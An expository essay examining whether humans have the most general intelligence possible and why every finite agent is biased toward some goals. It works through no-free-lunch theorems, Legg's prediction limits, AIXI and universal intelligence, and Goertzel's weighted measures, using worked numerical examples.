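# Whether humans are the most general intelligence possible, and why every real intelligence favours some goals over others

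## The two claims and the terms they use

General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, including ones nobody foresaw. Humans have a good deal of it, and other animals have some. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad ability, which most writers take to mean at least as broad as a human's. How much more general than humans machines could become depends partly on whether humans are already close to the most general intelligence possible, and on what "most general" could mean for minds that are good at different things.

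Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI, thinks that humans probably do not have the most general intelligence possible, and that every real general intelligence favours some goals and environments over others. He made both claims in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field's definitions, designs and metrics, and restated them in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), a long assessment of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

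The term "artificial general intelligence" is not much older. Goertzel says it spread through a book of research papers he co-edited in 2005 and a conference series that began the next year. He learned only later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in the 1990s. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes Goertzel's recollection that Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the term for the book's title. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term's familiarity gives a false impression of agreement about its meaning. Goertzel admits that no precise definition is widely accepted, but this doesn't bother him much, since biologists manage without a precise definition of life.

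### Goertzel's two claims

The claim about humans is the more cautious of the two. Goertzel doubts that humans have reached a "maximal level" of general intelligence, even if we judge them only by the aims and surroundings that evolution adapted them to. That last qualification makes the claim much bolder. Without it, the claim is easy to accept, because humans would do worse in environments they did not evolve for. Goertzel and Monroe remark, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, that people are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in 17 dimensions. With the qualification, Goertzel has to hold that something could outdo humans even at tasks they evolved to do, such as finding food or guessing a rival's intentions.

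Goertzel is more definite about bias. He argues that real systems have limited memory and time, so each learns some sorts of things far more efficiently than others and is "unacceptably slow" at some learning tasks. He writes that such systems are "inevitably somewhat biased toward certain sorts of goals and environments". Goertzel and Monroe trace the limit to physics, since quantum theory and special relativity cap the amount of information processing that a given amount of space, time and energy can support. They conclude that a totally general intelligence is a fiction, though possibly a useful mathematical one. Pei Wang, who took part in the discussions that led to the 2005 title, makes the limit part of his definition of intelligence in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He holds that an intelligent system must be able to work with insufficient knowledge and resources, because every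 concrete system has finite hardware.

Goertzel presents both claims as points of "reasonably broad agreement in the AI community", which is weak support. He attributes bias to a shortage of resources, but gives no reason in that passage for the claim about humans. The agreement is also incomplete, since Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that evolution can never produce anything smarter than human-type intelligence.

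### Goals, environments and contexts

Goertzel's short definition of general intelligence is "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources", as quoted in *What is AGI?* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 published definitions into one, which describes intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) compare the two definitions and find no fundamental disagreement, only a more practical emphasis in Goertzel's.

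In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) describes an agent that takes turns with its environment. The agent acts on the environment, which then returns an observation and a reward. A goal is a rule that sets the reward based on the history of the exchange so far. For example, it might give a reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 for everything else. A context is one goal paired with one environment, judged over a fixed period of time. An agent's performance level in a context is its average reward there, and its generality is how wide a range of contexts it handles well. Goertzel calls generality "largely orthogonal" to degree of ability and gives formulas for both.

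In this example, a taxi driver, a pocket calculator and a crow each attempt four tasks. The scores are invented and out of ten.

| Task | Taxi driver | Calculator | Crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two ten-digit numbers in a minute | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Take a passenger across town | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Find a day's food in a wood, without tools | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Get food out of an unfamiliar puzzle box | 10 | 0 | 6 |

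The calculator performs perfectly in one context but has almost no generality. The crow copes with two contexts, and since it has never seen the puzzle box before, its score of six there is better evidence of generality than its ten in the wood. Counting the contexts a system can handle is not enough to measure its generality. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that engineers assemble from the best narrow programs available. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, with no guarantee that it could transfer what it learned in one domain to another.

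Two drivers can differ in the same way. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes. Beth spends longer planning, but she can drive anywhere and work out how to avoid rush-hour traffic. Beth has greater generality but a lower performance level on Alice's routes. According to the article, nobody has yet turned this sort of comparison into a mature formal theory of generality.

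The word "humans" is also ambiguous. It could mean one person, the best person at each task, or humanity with all its tools. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that people vary in how many things they are good at. François Chollet, a Google researcher when he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), notes that pooling people over time or giving them outside aids makes them more general, though still not universal. Goertzel probably means the unaided individual, since he measures humans against what they evolved for.

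### Three meanings of "maximal"

Goertzel does not say what he means by a maximal level, and the phrase has at least three meanings that come apart.

It could mean the highest score on some overall measure. If we add up the columns, the driver wins with 22 points to the crow's 16 and the calculator's 10. If we count the woodland task three times, the crow wins, 36 to 28. The method of combining scores matters as much as the weights. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. It takes an agent's power to be the product of the three, on the grounds that a more rounded rival would overpower any being that was very weak in one of them. If one agent scores 90, 90 and 10 and another scores 50 in each, the first wins by addition, 190 to 150, but the second wins by multiplication, 125,000 to 81,000.

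No natural fact determines the right formula. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says that no general measure of performance is meaningful across the space of possible minds, even though people talk as if animals, humans and superhuman machines sat on one rough spectrum. People also tend to choose measures that favour them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) observes that ranking species by technology or cultural complexity means ranking them by the distinctive products of human intelligence. Formal measures of intelligence and average benchmark scores can help show whether a machine outscores humans, but people will find them persuasive only if they already accept the weights used.

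A maximal intelligence could instead be one that can learn the widest range of things. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", which does not depend on speed. If a person with enough time and paper could follow any program that a computer can run, humans might already have the widest possible range, and a machine that was merely faster would not be a counterexample. Arguments from the theory of computation have force when intelligence is measured by range. The dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general at all also concerns range. In a remark that Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), LeCun says that people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the tasks outside their comprehension. Chollet, who treats efficiency and range separately, sees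 no reason in advance to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and also allows for systems with a broader scope of application.

"Maximal" could also mean that no physically possible agent dominates humans. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every context under consideration and better in at least one, so this definition doesn't use weights. Goertzel comes closest to it when he imagines searching for programs that are Pareto-optimal over several goals, meaning that no other program does better on one goal without doing worse on another. No agent in the table dominates another. The driver beats the calculator on three of the four tasks but loses at multiplication. Without the woodland task, though, the driver would dominate the crow.

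Being undominated is a modest distinction, so it is hard to show that humans lack it. Doing so would take a single agent that is at least as good as people in every context and better in at least one. A thousand machines, each better than people at one task and useless at the rest, would not be enough. A quick argument suggests that such an agent is possible. With a calculator, the driver scores 10, 9, 3 and 10, which dominates both the calculator and the driver without one. A human with a calculator built into the brain would seem to dominate the rest of the species in the same way. But the extra circuitry takes up space and energy, so if one of the contexts is a hungry winter, the plain brain may do better there. Biological evidence about what brains require, and what animals give up to have them, therefore matters most on this meaning of "maximal".

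The list of contexts also needs a limit. If any two agents would act differently in the same situation, and neither knows which action will earn a reward, someone can always describe one context that rewards only the first agent's action and another that rewards only the second's. So if every conceivable context counts, no agent dominates any other, and humans and crows are both undominated.

### What an agent is good at and what it wants

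In Goertzel's sense, an agent is biased toward some kinds of goals if it achieves them better, or more efficiently, than others. This is different from having a final goal, which is something the agent pursues for its own sake. The two are hard to tell apart in a chess engine, which is good at winning chess games and has no other objective. In a broader agent they can differ. A man with a gift for finding his way may drive a taxi for the money and care only about his garden. Similarly, if engineers built a broad agent with a chess engine inside it, the agent's skill at chess would not determine whether it wanted to win, or wanted to play at all.

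Goertzel's formal scheme separates what an agent wants from what it is good at. The agent receives its goal as an input, alongside its observations, and the weight of each goal is part of the measure used to assess the agent. In evolved creatures, wants and talents tend to go together because natural selection shaped both. Goertzel and Monroe think that human intelligence grew largely out of the need to deal with other humans, and most people both like being with others and are fairly good at it. But this link comes from a shared history, so we can't infer what an agent will try to do just from knowing that it has finite resources and must therefore be better at some things than others.

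### How the claims pull against each other

If every agent's ability is relative to goals and environments, it is not obvious by what measure humans could fall short of the maximum. An agent that outperforms them in 17 dimensions may do very badly in three others. The two claims are consistent, but anyone who calls a machine more intelligent than humans has to state a range of tasks, and then either say how to weigh them or argue that the machine dominates humans across that range.

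Goertzel's clause about evolution specifies a range, which makes the bolder version of his claim about humans the clearer one. Bias supports that version least, though. If every finite agent is bad at something, then humans are too, and some possible agent is very likely better at it. But by the same reasoning, evolution used its limited resources to make humans good at what they had to do to survive, so they should be hardest to beat at those tasks. The bolder claim needs its own evidence, from biology or from machines that compete with people at familiar tasks.

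Chollet deals with the problem by limiting the range to tasks that matter to humans. He thinks it is "conceptually unsound" to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, and he compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can climb Everest or swim the Channel, which is far more than life on the savanna required. The same person would be helpless on Venus. He thinks a machine could surpass people within the human range.

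Goertzel proposes a similar standard, Human-Capable AGI, which requires a system to be at least as intelligent as people on each significant dimension of human intelligence. Meeting it would almost amount to dominance over that list of dimensions. If the system also exceeded people on even one of them, it would show that humans are not maximal over the list, if we ignore the energy it used. Goertzel expects any machine that meets the standard to be vastly superhuman in several respects, since computers already multiply large numbers and solve algebra equations far better than people do. *Unsocial Intelligence* notes, however, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom denied in 2014 that superintelligence has to be general at all.

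## Why no finite agent can be good at every task

Goertzel attributes bias to limited memory and time, but a learning agent would be biased even with unlimited amounts of both. It has to guess about cases it hasn't met, and no single way of guessing is right in every possible world. The no-free-lunch theorems, the best-known results on this subject, fall well short of proving that general intelligence is impossible, though people often cite them to argue that it is.

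### The no-free-lunch theorems

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for search in 1997. In the learning version, a learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and then has to label the others. If the labels are yes or no, every learner's error on those other inputs averages exactly one half across all possible ways of labelling the full set, with each given the same weight. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory* that the proof depends on treating all the possible labellings as equally likely.

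The smallest useful case has two-bit inputs. Suppose berries differ only in being red or green and shiny or dull, which makes four kinds. Each kind is either safe or poisonous, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible worlds. A forager has learned whether three of the kinds are safe and wants to know about the fourth.

| Berry | What the forager knows | Remaining possibility A | Remaining possibility B |
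|---|---|---|---|
| Red, shiny | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Red, dull | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Green, shiny | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Green, dull | Nothing | Safe | Poisonous |

The other 14 possibilities conflict with what the forager knows. In A, red berries are poisonous and green ones are safe. In B, every berry is poisonous except the shiny green ones. If A and B are equally likely, either bet has an even chance of being right, although most people would bet on A because it is simpler. This holds whatever the three known labels are, so every learner is right about the last berry in exactly 8 of the 16 worlds, including a learner that ignores the evidence and one that always picks the more complicated rule.

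Across all possible histories, learners have the same distribution of scores, not just the same average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, based only on the previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one.

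Wolpert doesn't score the learner on inputs it has already seen, because it could do well on those by memorising them. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes a matching rule for search, in which an algorithm gets no credit for returning to a good point it has already found. Under this rule, an algorithm that looks for the highest point in an unknown landscape by heading uphill does no better than one that heads downhill, averaged over all possible landscapes.

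### What the equal weighting assumes

Giving every possibility the same weight rules out learning from the start, even though it looks like a neutral way to express ignorance. It makes the label of each new berry a coin toss, whatever the others turned out to be, so all methods do equally badly.

Wolpert argues that anyone who thinks the real world suits their favourite method has to show it, because for each way of weighting the possibilities that favours one method, another weighting favours its rival. He never claimed that all methods are equally good in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs a justification too, and that treating all the weightings alike repeats the original assumption one level up. They seem right, because not knowing which patterns the world has is no reason to believe that it has none.

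They still accept a weaker claim that doesn't depend on averaging. Any fixed method of drawing conclusions from data will do badly in some situation where another method does well. In a world where only shiny green berries are safe, a forager who judges by colour alone will make mistakes that one who prefers the complicated rule will avoid. A learner's inductive bias is what makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Without such a bias, the forager would have no basis for predicting whether the fourth berry is safe.

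Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms are not fixed methods in this sense, because they take a model of the problem as an input alongside the data. They think we should judge such an algorithm by how well it does given the model, and that some algorithms are better than others by this standard. This is a fair defence of the algorithms, but somebody still has to choose the model. An engineer can choose it for a tool, but an agent that has to manage on its own must choose for itself, and its way of choosing is then part of its bias.

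### LeCun's counting argument

Yann LeCun argues that no agent can be good at every task because its storage is finite. Demis Hassabis, who disagrees with LeCun about whether human intelligence is general, conceded in December 2025 that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

LeCun argues by counting visual tasks. About a million nerve fibres carry signals from the eye to the brain. If we treat each signal as on or off, a visual task with a yes/no answer is a function from a million bits to one bit. There are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions.

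No brain could represent all of these functions. Suppose, generously, that a brain has a quadrillion synapses and that each can take about a thousand distinct settings, or 10 bits. Describing the brain's wiring in full then takes 10 quadrillion bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 10 quadrillion different brains. That exponent has 17 digits, while the exponent for the number of functions has 301,030. In the position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) conclude that people can represent only a minute fraction of the possible functions.

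The count is sound, but it works with far fewer than a million signals. On the same figures, 54 are too many, because 2⁵⁴ is about 18 quadrillion. The argument also applies to any physical device. A machine with a hundred million times the brain's storage could store any yes/no function on 79 signals, compared with 53 for the brain. So the argument can't show that humans are specialised in a way machines might avoid.

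It also shows very little about what people are missing. Almost all of these functions are arbitrary lists of answers, with no description much shorter than the list, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to compute one. Few people would call a brain more general if it gave up recognising faces to compute some of these functions. LeCun is right that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible functions, but that fraction could still include nearly everything worth doing.

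### Legg's result about prediction

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved a limit on programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. The proof doesn't rely on averaging over all problems or on finite storage. A program can use as much time and memory as it needs, as long as it always gives an answer eventually. The sequence has to be computable, which means that some program generates it. A predictor learns a sequence if, after a finite number of mistakes, it is always right.

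Legg shows that every such predictor fails completely on some computable sequence. We can build that sequence one digit at a time by running the predictor on the digits so far and writing down the opposite of its prediction. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every digit wrong even though the pattern is simple. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because we can always write down the less probable digit, and the predictor will do no better than chance.

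The recipe is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so the sequence it generates cannot be much more complex than the predictor. "Complex" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must therefore have a complexity of about a million bits or more. Otherwise, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it can learn.

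Legg also shows that slightly more than a million bits is enough. The predictor runs every program of up to a million bits in parallel and predicts the next digit from one whose output matches the digits so far. Most of the predictor's bits store the number of those programs that produce digits forever, which determines how many outputs it has to wait for.

The limit applies to learning *all* the sequences up to a given complexity, so a simple predictor can still learn some very complex ones. For instance, a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all 0s after some point, however complex the beginning.

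### Why there is no best computable predictor

Any computable predictor can therefore be improved. A predictor's nemesis is the sequence that defeats it. We can modify the predictor so that it predicts the nemesis's next digit whenever the digits so far match the nemesis, and otherwise predicts what it did before. The modified predictor makes no mistakes on the nemesis. Every other sequence differs from the nemesis at some point, and after that the two predictors behave identically. So the modified predictor can learn everything the original could, plus one more sequence. But it is also computable, so it has its own nemesis, and we can modify it again.

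The philosopher Gordon Belot collects results of this kind in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020). As Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise them, for every learning method there is a strictly better one, and also an "evil twin" that does well only in situations where the original does not.

Under Legg's scoring, every computable predictor has another that dominates it. If human prediction is computable, then humans are not maximal either. This result supports Goertzel only weakly, though, because the better predictor is better at just one sequence, which someone constructed to make its rival fail.

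The modified predictor's win also depends on ignoring any finite number of mistakes. If we count mistakes, it makes one more than the original on every sequence whose first digit differs from the nemesis's. Its gains and losses cancel exactly when averaged over all sequences of a given length, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

In theory, one method can learn every computable sequence. Ray Solomonoff proposed combining the predictions of all computable hypotheses, with more weight on the simpler ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that such a mixture is reliable whichever computable hypothesis is true, and the idealised agent AIXI uses the same idea. However, no program can carry out this method, and if one could, there would be a computable sequence it failed to learn.

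Predictors are also limited by time. The sequences that defeat every simple predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short program can learn any sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, which surely covers anything a person or a computer will ever generate. But before predicting the next digit, the program runs every program of up to *n* digits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. By the hundredth digit, that comes to more than 10⁶⁰ steps.

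Every predictor that has to answer in a reasonable time fails even on some sequence that a practical computer could produce. The computer runs the predictor and writes down the opposite of each digit it predicts, which takes hardly longer than running the predictor alone. Of these results, this one comes closest to Goertzel's claim that limited resources make bias inevitable.

### Why one learner can still do well at many real tasks

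How much this matters depends on which problems an agent faces. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that the no-free-lunch theorems have no direct relevance to building learning systems, because real problems look nothing like a uniform draw from all possible ones.

Nearly all possible datasets are patternless. For strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, programs at least 20 digits shorter can produce at most about one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels in a large dataset are random, almost certainly no model of limited size can fit them appreciably better than guesswork.

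Unlike random labels, real labels can often be compressed. The team trained neural networks on tables of data from various sources and on two standard collections of small images, then used the networks to compress the labels. A network that predicts labels better than chance can serve as a code for them, because only the labels it predicts poorly take up much space. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels were far smaller than random labels would allow, even with the size of the network included. With extremely high confidence, the team could reject the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

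A learner can be good at patterned problems without giving up much elsewhere. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label them with yes or no. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ of these labellings have a description shorter than 100 bits. If a learner got every one of those right, then by Wolpert's theorem it would have to do worse than chance on the rest, but only by about one part in 2⁹²⁵ on average.

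Goldblum and colleagues tested whether each field has its own kind of pattern and needs its own kind of learner. They used convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The team turned rows of tabular data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into small pictures with one pixel for each column, so neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other. The networks still performed well, and the team could explain almost all of that success by a general bias towards simple solutions.

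Language models show a similar preference. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and the effect was stronger in the larger versions. Untrained copies of GPT-2 with random settings also produced simple, repetitive strings much more often than complicated ones, so training on human text may not fully explain the preference.

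This evidence is good enough to defeat the argument that every problem needs its own specialist, but it has two weaknesses. People tend to collect a dataset when they expect to predict something from it, so the tests cover problems that humans already thought learnable. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the data. "Red berries are poisonous" is a short rule for an animal that can see red, but a long one for an animal that has to infer colour from something else. The choice of language makes little difference to the Kolmogorov complexity of large objects, but it can matter a lot when a learner has seen only three berries.

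A preference for simplicity is still a bias, as Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge. They note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computing on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many algorithms that are short to write down. Other researchers had found that transformers failed at simple problems with a recursive structure, in which the solution contains solutions to smaller versions of the same problem.

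MIT's Poggio Lab suggests in a post that the world suits learners like these because any function a computer can work out efficiently must break down into small parts, each with only a few inputs. A learner that looks for such parts would then have an advantage on any problem of this kind. This can't be the whole explanation, because modern ciphers are also quick to compute and made of small parts, yet their designers intend them to be impossible to learn from examples. The post adds a further, more conjectural condition to explain why simple algorithms can find good solutions.

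### How narrow an agent has to be

Goldfeder and colleagues, who use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject AGI as an aim, argue that if an agent divides a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument isn't decisive, because not every task needs its own share. A person who studies the map of a town doesn't have to learn each journey separately. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. So the resources an agent needs to learn many tasks depend on how much the tasks have in common, which the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't specify.

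An experiment by Goldblum and colleagues shows the benefits and drawbacks of combining specialists. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on small collections of images and poorly on a large one, while a bigger network called ViT does the reverse. The team trained both and blended their outputs, with a penalty for relying on ViT so that the blend would use it only when the data justified the extra complexity. The blend was competitive with the better network on small and large collections alike, without anyone having to choose between the two by hand. But it has to train and run both networks, so on any one collection it uses more computation than the better-suited network alone, and an agent short of energy might do better to specialise.

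Choosing between specialists takes surprisingly little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test cases, and the chosen model's error on new cases would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. But trying out 100 million models would take a great deal of computing, so the agent is again limited more by its resources than by a shortage of evidence about which model is best.

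Some bias is therefore unavoidable, but none of these theorems sets a useful limit on how general an agent can be. They apply to brains and computers alike, and almost all the failures they guarantee involve problems that nobody has any reason to solve. A machine could fail on as large a share of all possible problems as a human does and still outperform people at every task they care about.

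## Measures of intelligence that depend on goals and environments

If every possible problem counts equally, all learners score the same, so a useful measure of general intelligence has to weight some problems more than others. Researchers have proposed several formulas, which differ in how they set the weights and in whether they penalise an agent for using a lot of resources or needing a lot of practice. Humans can rank almost anywhere, depending on the formula.

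### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned their verbal definition into a formula. They wanted a single scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ was unsuitable because it only ranks a person relative to other people, and some machines might be better than others by many orders of magnitude. They also couldn't assume that a machine would understand instructions, so the agent in their scheme discovers its goal through rewards, as a laboratory animal does.

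The formula covers every environment that a computer program could produce, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1:

universal intelligence = the sum, over all these environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected total reward in the environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs a 30-bit program counts about a millionth as much as one that needs 10 bits. The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. Nobody can work out an exact score, because no program can find K for every environment.

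The weights express Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that some intelligence tests already depend on it. In Raven's progressive matrices, people see a short sequence of shapes and choose the next one, and the right answer continues the simplest pattern.

### AIXI

The measure grew out of AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter described in 2000. AIXI applies Solomonoff's weighting to all computable environments. It updates the weights as observations arrive and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Since AIXI maximises the same weighted sum that defines universal intelligence, no agent can score higher.

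No computer could run AIXI. Goertzel describes a cut-down version, AIXItl, which searches all programs up to a set length and running time before each action. This search is computable but infeasible, since there are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that computable agents can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as we like. In its version of the measure, rewards in the distant future count for very little. A program could therefore store a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to some late step, act arbitrarily after that, and lose almost nothing. The table exists mathematically, although nobody could compile it. Such a program wouldn't learn anything, so a very high score doesn't require learning.

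### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given unlimited time and memory. Switching to another such machine changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator program can convert between the two. The switch does limited harm to prediction, since Solomonoff's method makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes if it starts from a different machine.

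Leike and Hutter found that an agent's intelligence score can depend almost entirely on how much weight the measure gives each environment. If we know AIXI's first action, we can describe an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. We then give this environment 99.9% of the weight and divide the remaining 0.1% among all the environments in their original proportions. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new measure is as universal as the old one. But the AIXI designed for the original weights now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

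We can also rig the measure in an agent's favour. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as "do nothing". They construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

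An AIXI that starts with these weights will never find evidence against the threat, because the two possibilities look identical as long as it obeys. Deviating could bring a reward only if the ordinary mixture is the true one, so the expected reward from deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, that is just under 0.01, and AIXI will stick to the policy as long as it expects to earn at least about that much from it. With a small enough ε, the best possible agent does nothing for as long as the rewards matter, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost the maximum.

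Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". In 2007, Legg and Hutter had argued that their definition of it was unbiased and objective, according to a 2022 summary on the Alignment Forum.

An agent's mistakes can be permanent, whereas a predictor that guesses wrong still sees the next digit. And if an agent avoids an action because it expects a bad result, it never learns what the action would have brought. More exploration would help. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine we choose. But it has to try actions that it expects are probably very harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also strange, since an agent can satisfy it by entering a trap and then making the best of the little reward available there.

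Doing without weights doesn't rescue the ranking either. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates another, even if only computable environments count.

We could try to exclude the rigged machines by requiring that a machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with only a short translator, and that the ordinary machine can run the first machine's programs with a short translator too. The first requirement excludes very little, since a machine rigged with an ε of 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits. The second is stricter because the translator has to contain the favoured policy. This rules out machines that favour a complicated policy, but not those that favour a simple one such as "do nothing".

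Someone still has to decide which machine counts as ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural average over all universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such average exists. The weights that two reasonable choices of machine give to the same environment can also differ by a factor of about 10³⁰ if the program that translates between them is 100 bits long.

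### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to favouring simpler environments at all. They welcome judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but they know of no serious reason to think that simpler environments are more likely to be real. People disagree about what "simple" means, and nature contains both simple things, such as elementary particles, and complex ones, such as the planets they make up. They accept that simple algorithms can save computation. They also quote Sterkenburg's argument that a preference for simplicity can help a learner generalise even if the truth isn't simple, but neither point shows that simple environments are more probable.

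Dominitz and Manski's main example is missing data. Suppose half the people a pollster contacts reply, and 60% of those support a certain candidate. The candidate's true support could be anything from 30%, if none of the others agree, to 80%, if all of them do. The replies are no evidence that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did, although that is the simplest hypothesis. Contacting more people won't narrow the range if only half of them answer, and recent American election polls often have response rates below 2%. Dominitz and Manski would consider the whole range and reject any choice that another one dominates. They think there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no uniquely best one.

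A measure like Legg and Hutter's has to favour simple environments to some extent. The weights of infinitely many environments can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero, and only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, so sufficiently complex environments must each get very little weight. Goldblum and colleagues' compression tests are also some evidence that real problems are much more orderly than random ones. But none of this shows that each extra bit of program length should halve an environment's weight, or which machine should be used to measure that length. Dominitz and Manski's criticism is therefore a good reason not to treat universal intelligence as the one correct measure, though that measure may still be a sensible choice for some purposes.

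### Goertzel's three measures

In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) lets the user choose the weights. He aims to describe the kind of intelligence that humans and practical AI systems have, which is partly universal and partly specialised. Goertzel and Monroe expect any intelligence with limited resources to have this mixture, because some of its structure will reflect the tasks and environments in which it developed.

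His basic measure, pragmatic general intelligence, is a weighted sum like Legg and Hutter's, except that goals and environments have separate weights:

pragmatic general intelligence = the sum, over all contexts, of (weight of the environment) × (weight of the goal in that environment) × (expected reward)

The full formula also leaves out periods too short or too long for judging the goal, using a term that is 0 for those periods and 1 for all others. One afternoon, for example, is too short a period for judging a farmer's harvest.

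The second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the reward in each context by the resources the agent uses there. Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into one number for simplicity. If that number varies by chance, the formula averages over its possible values.

The third measure is intellectual breadth. Each context contributes the agent's expected reward per unit of resources, multiplied by the context's weight. Breadth is the entropy of the contexts' shares of the total, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is zero if one context accounts for the whole total, and highest if all contexts contribute equally. With two contexts, the maximum is 1 bit.

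Suppose there are only two kinds of context, foraging and bargaining. Agent 1 scores 0.9 at foraging and 0.2 at bargaining, while agent 2 scores 0.5 and 0.6. Agent 1 uses 10 units of resources in either context, and agent 2 uses 4.

| Measure | Weights (foraging / bargaining) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic general intelligence | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Pragmatic general intelligence | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
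| Efficient version | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Efficient version | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.145 |
| Breadth, in bits | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Breadth, in bits | 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

If foraging matters most, agent 1 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and agent 2 scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. If bargaining matters most, agent 2 scores higher, and with equal weights they tie at 0.55. Agent 1's lead under the first set of weights disappears once we account for resources, because it uses two and a half times as many as agent 2 to score about one and a half times as high.

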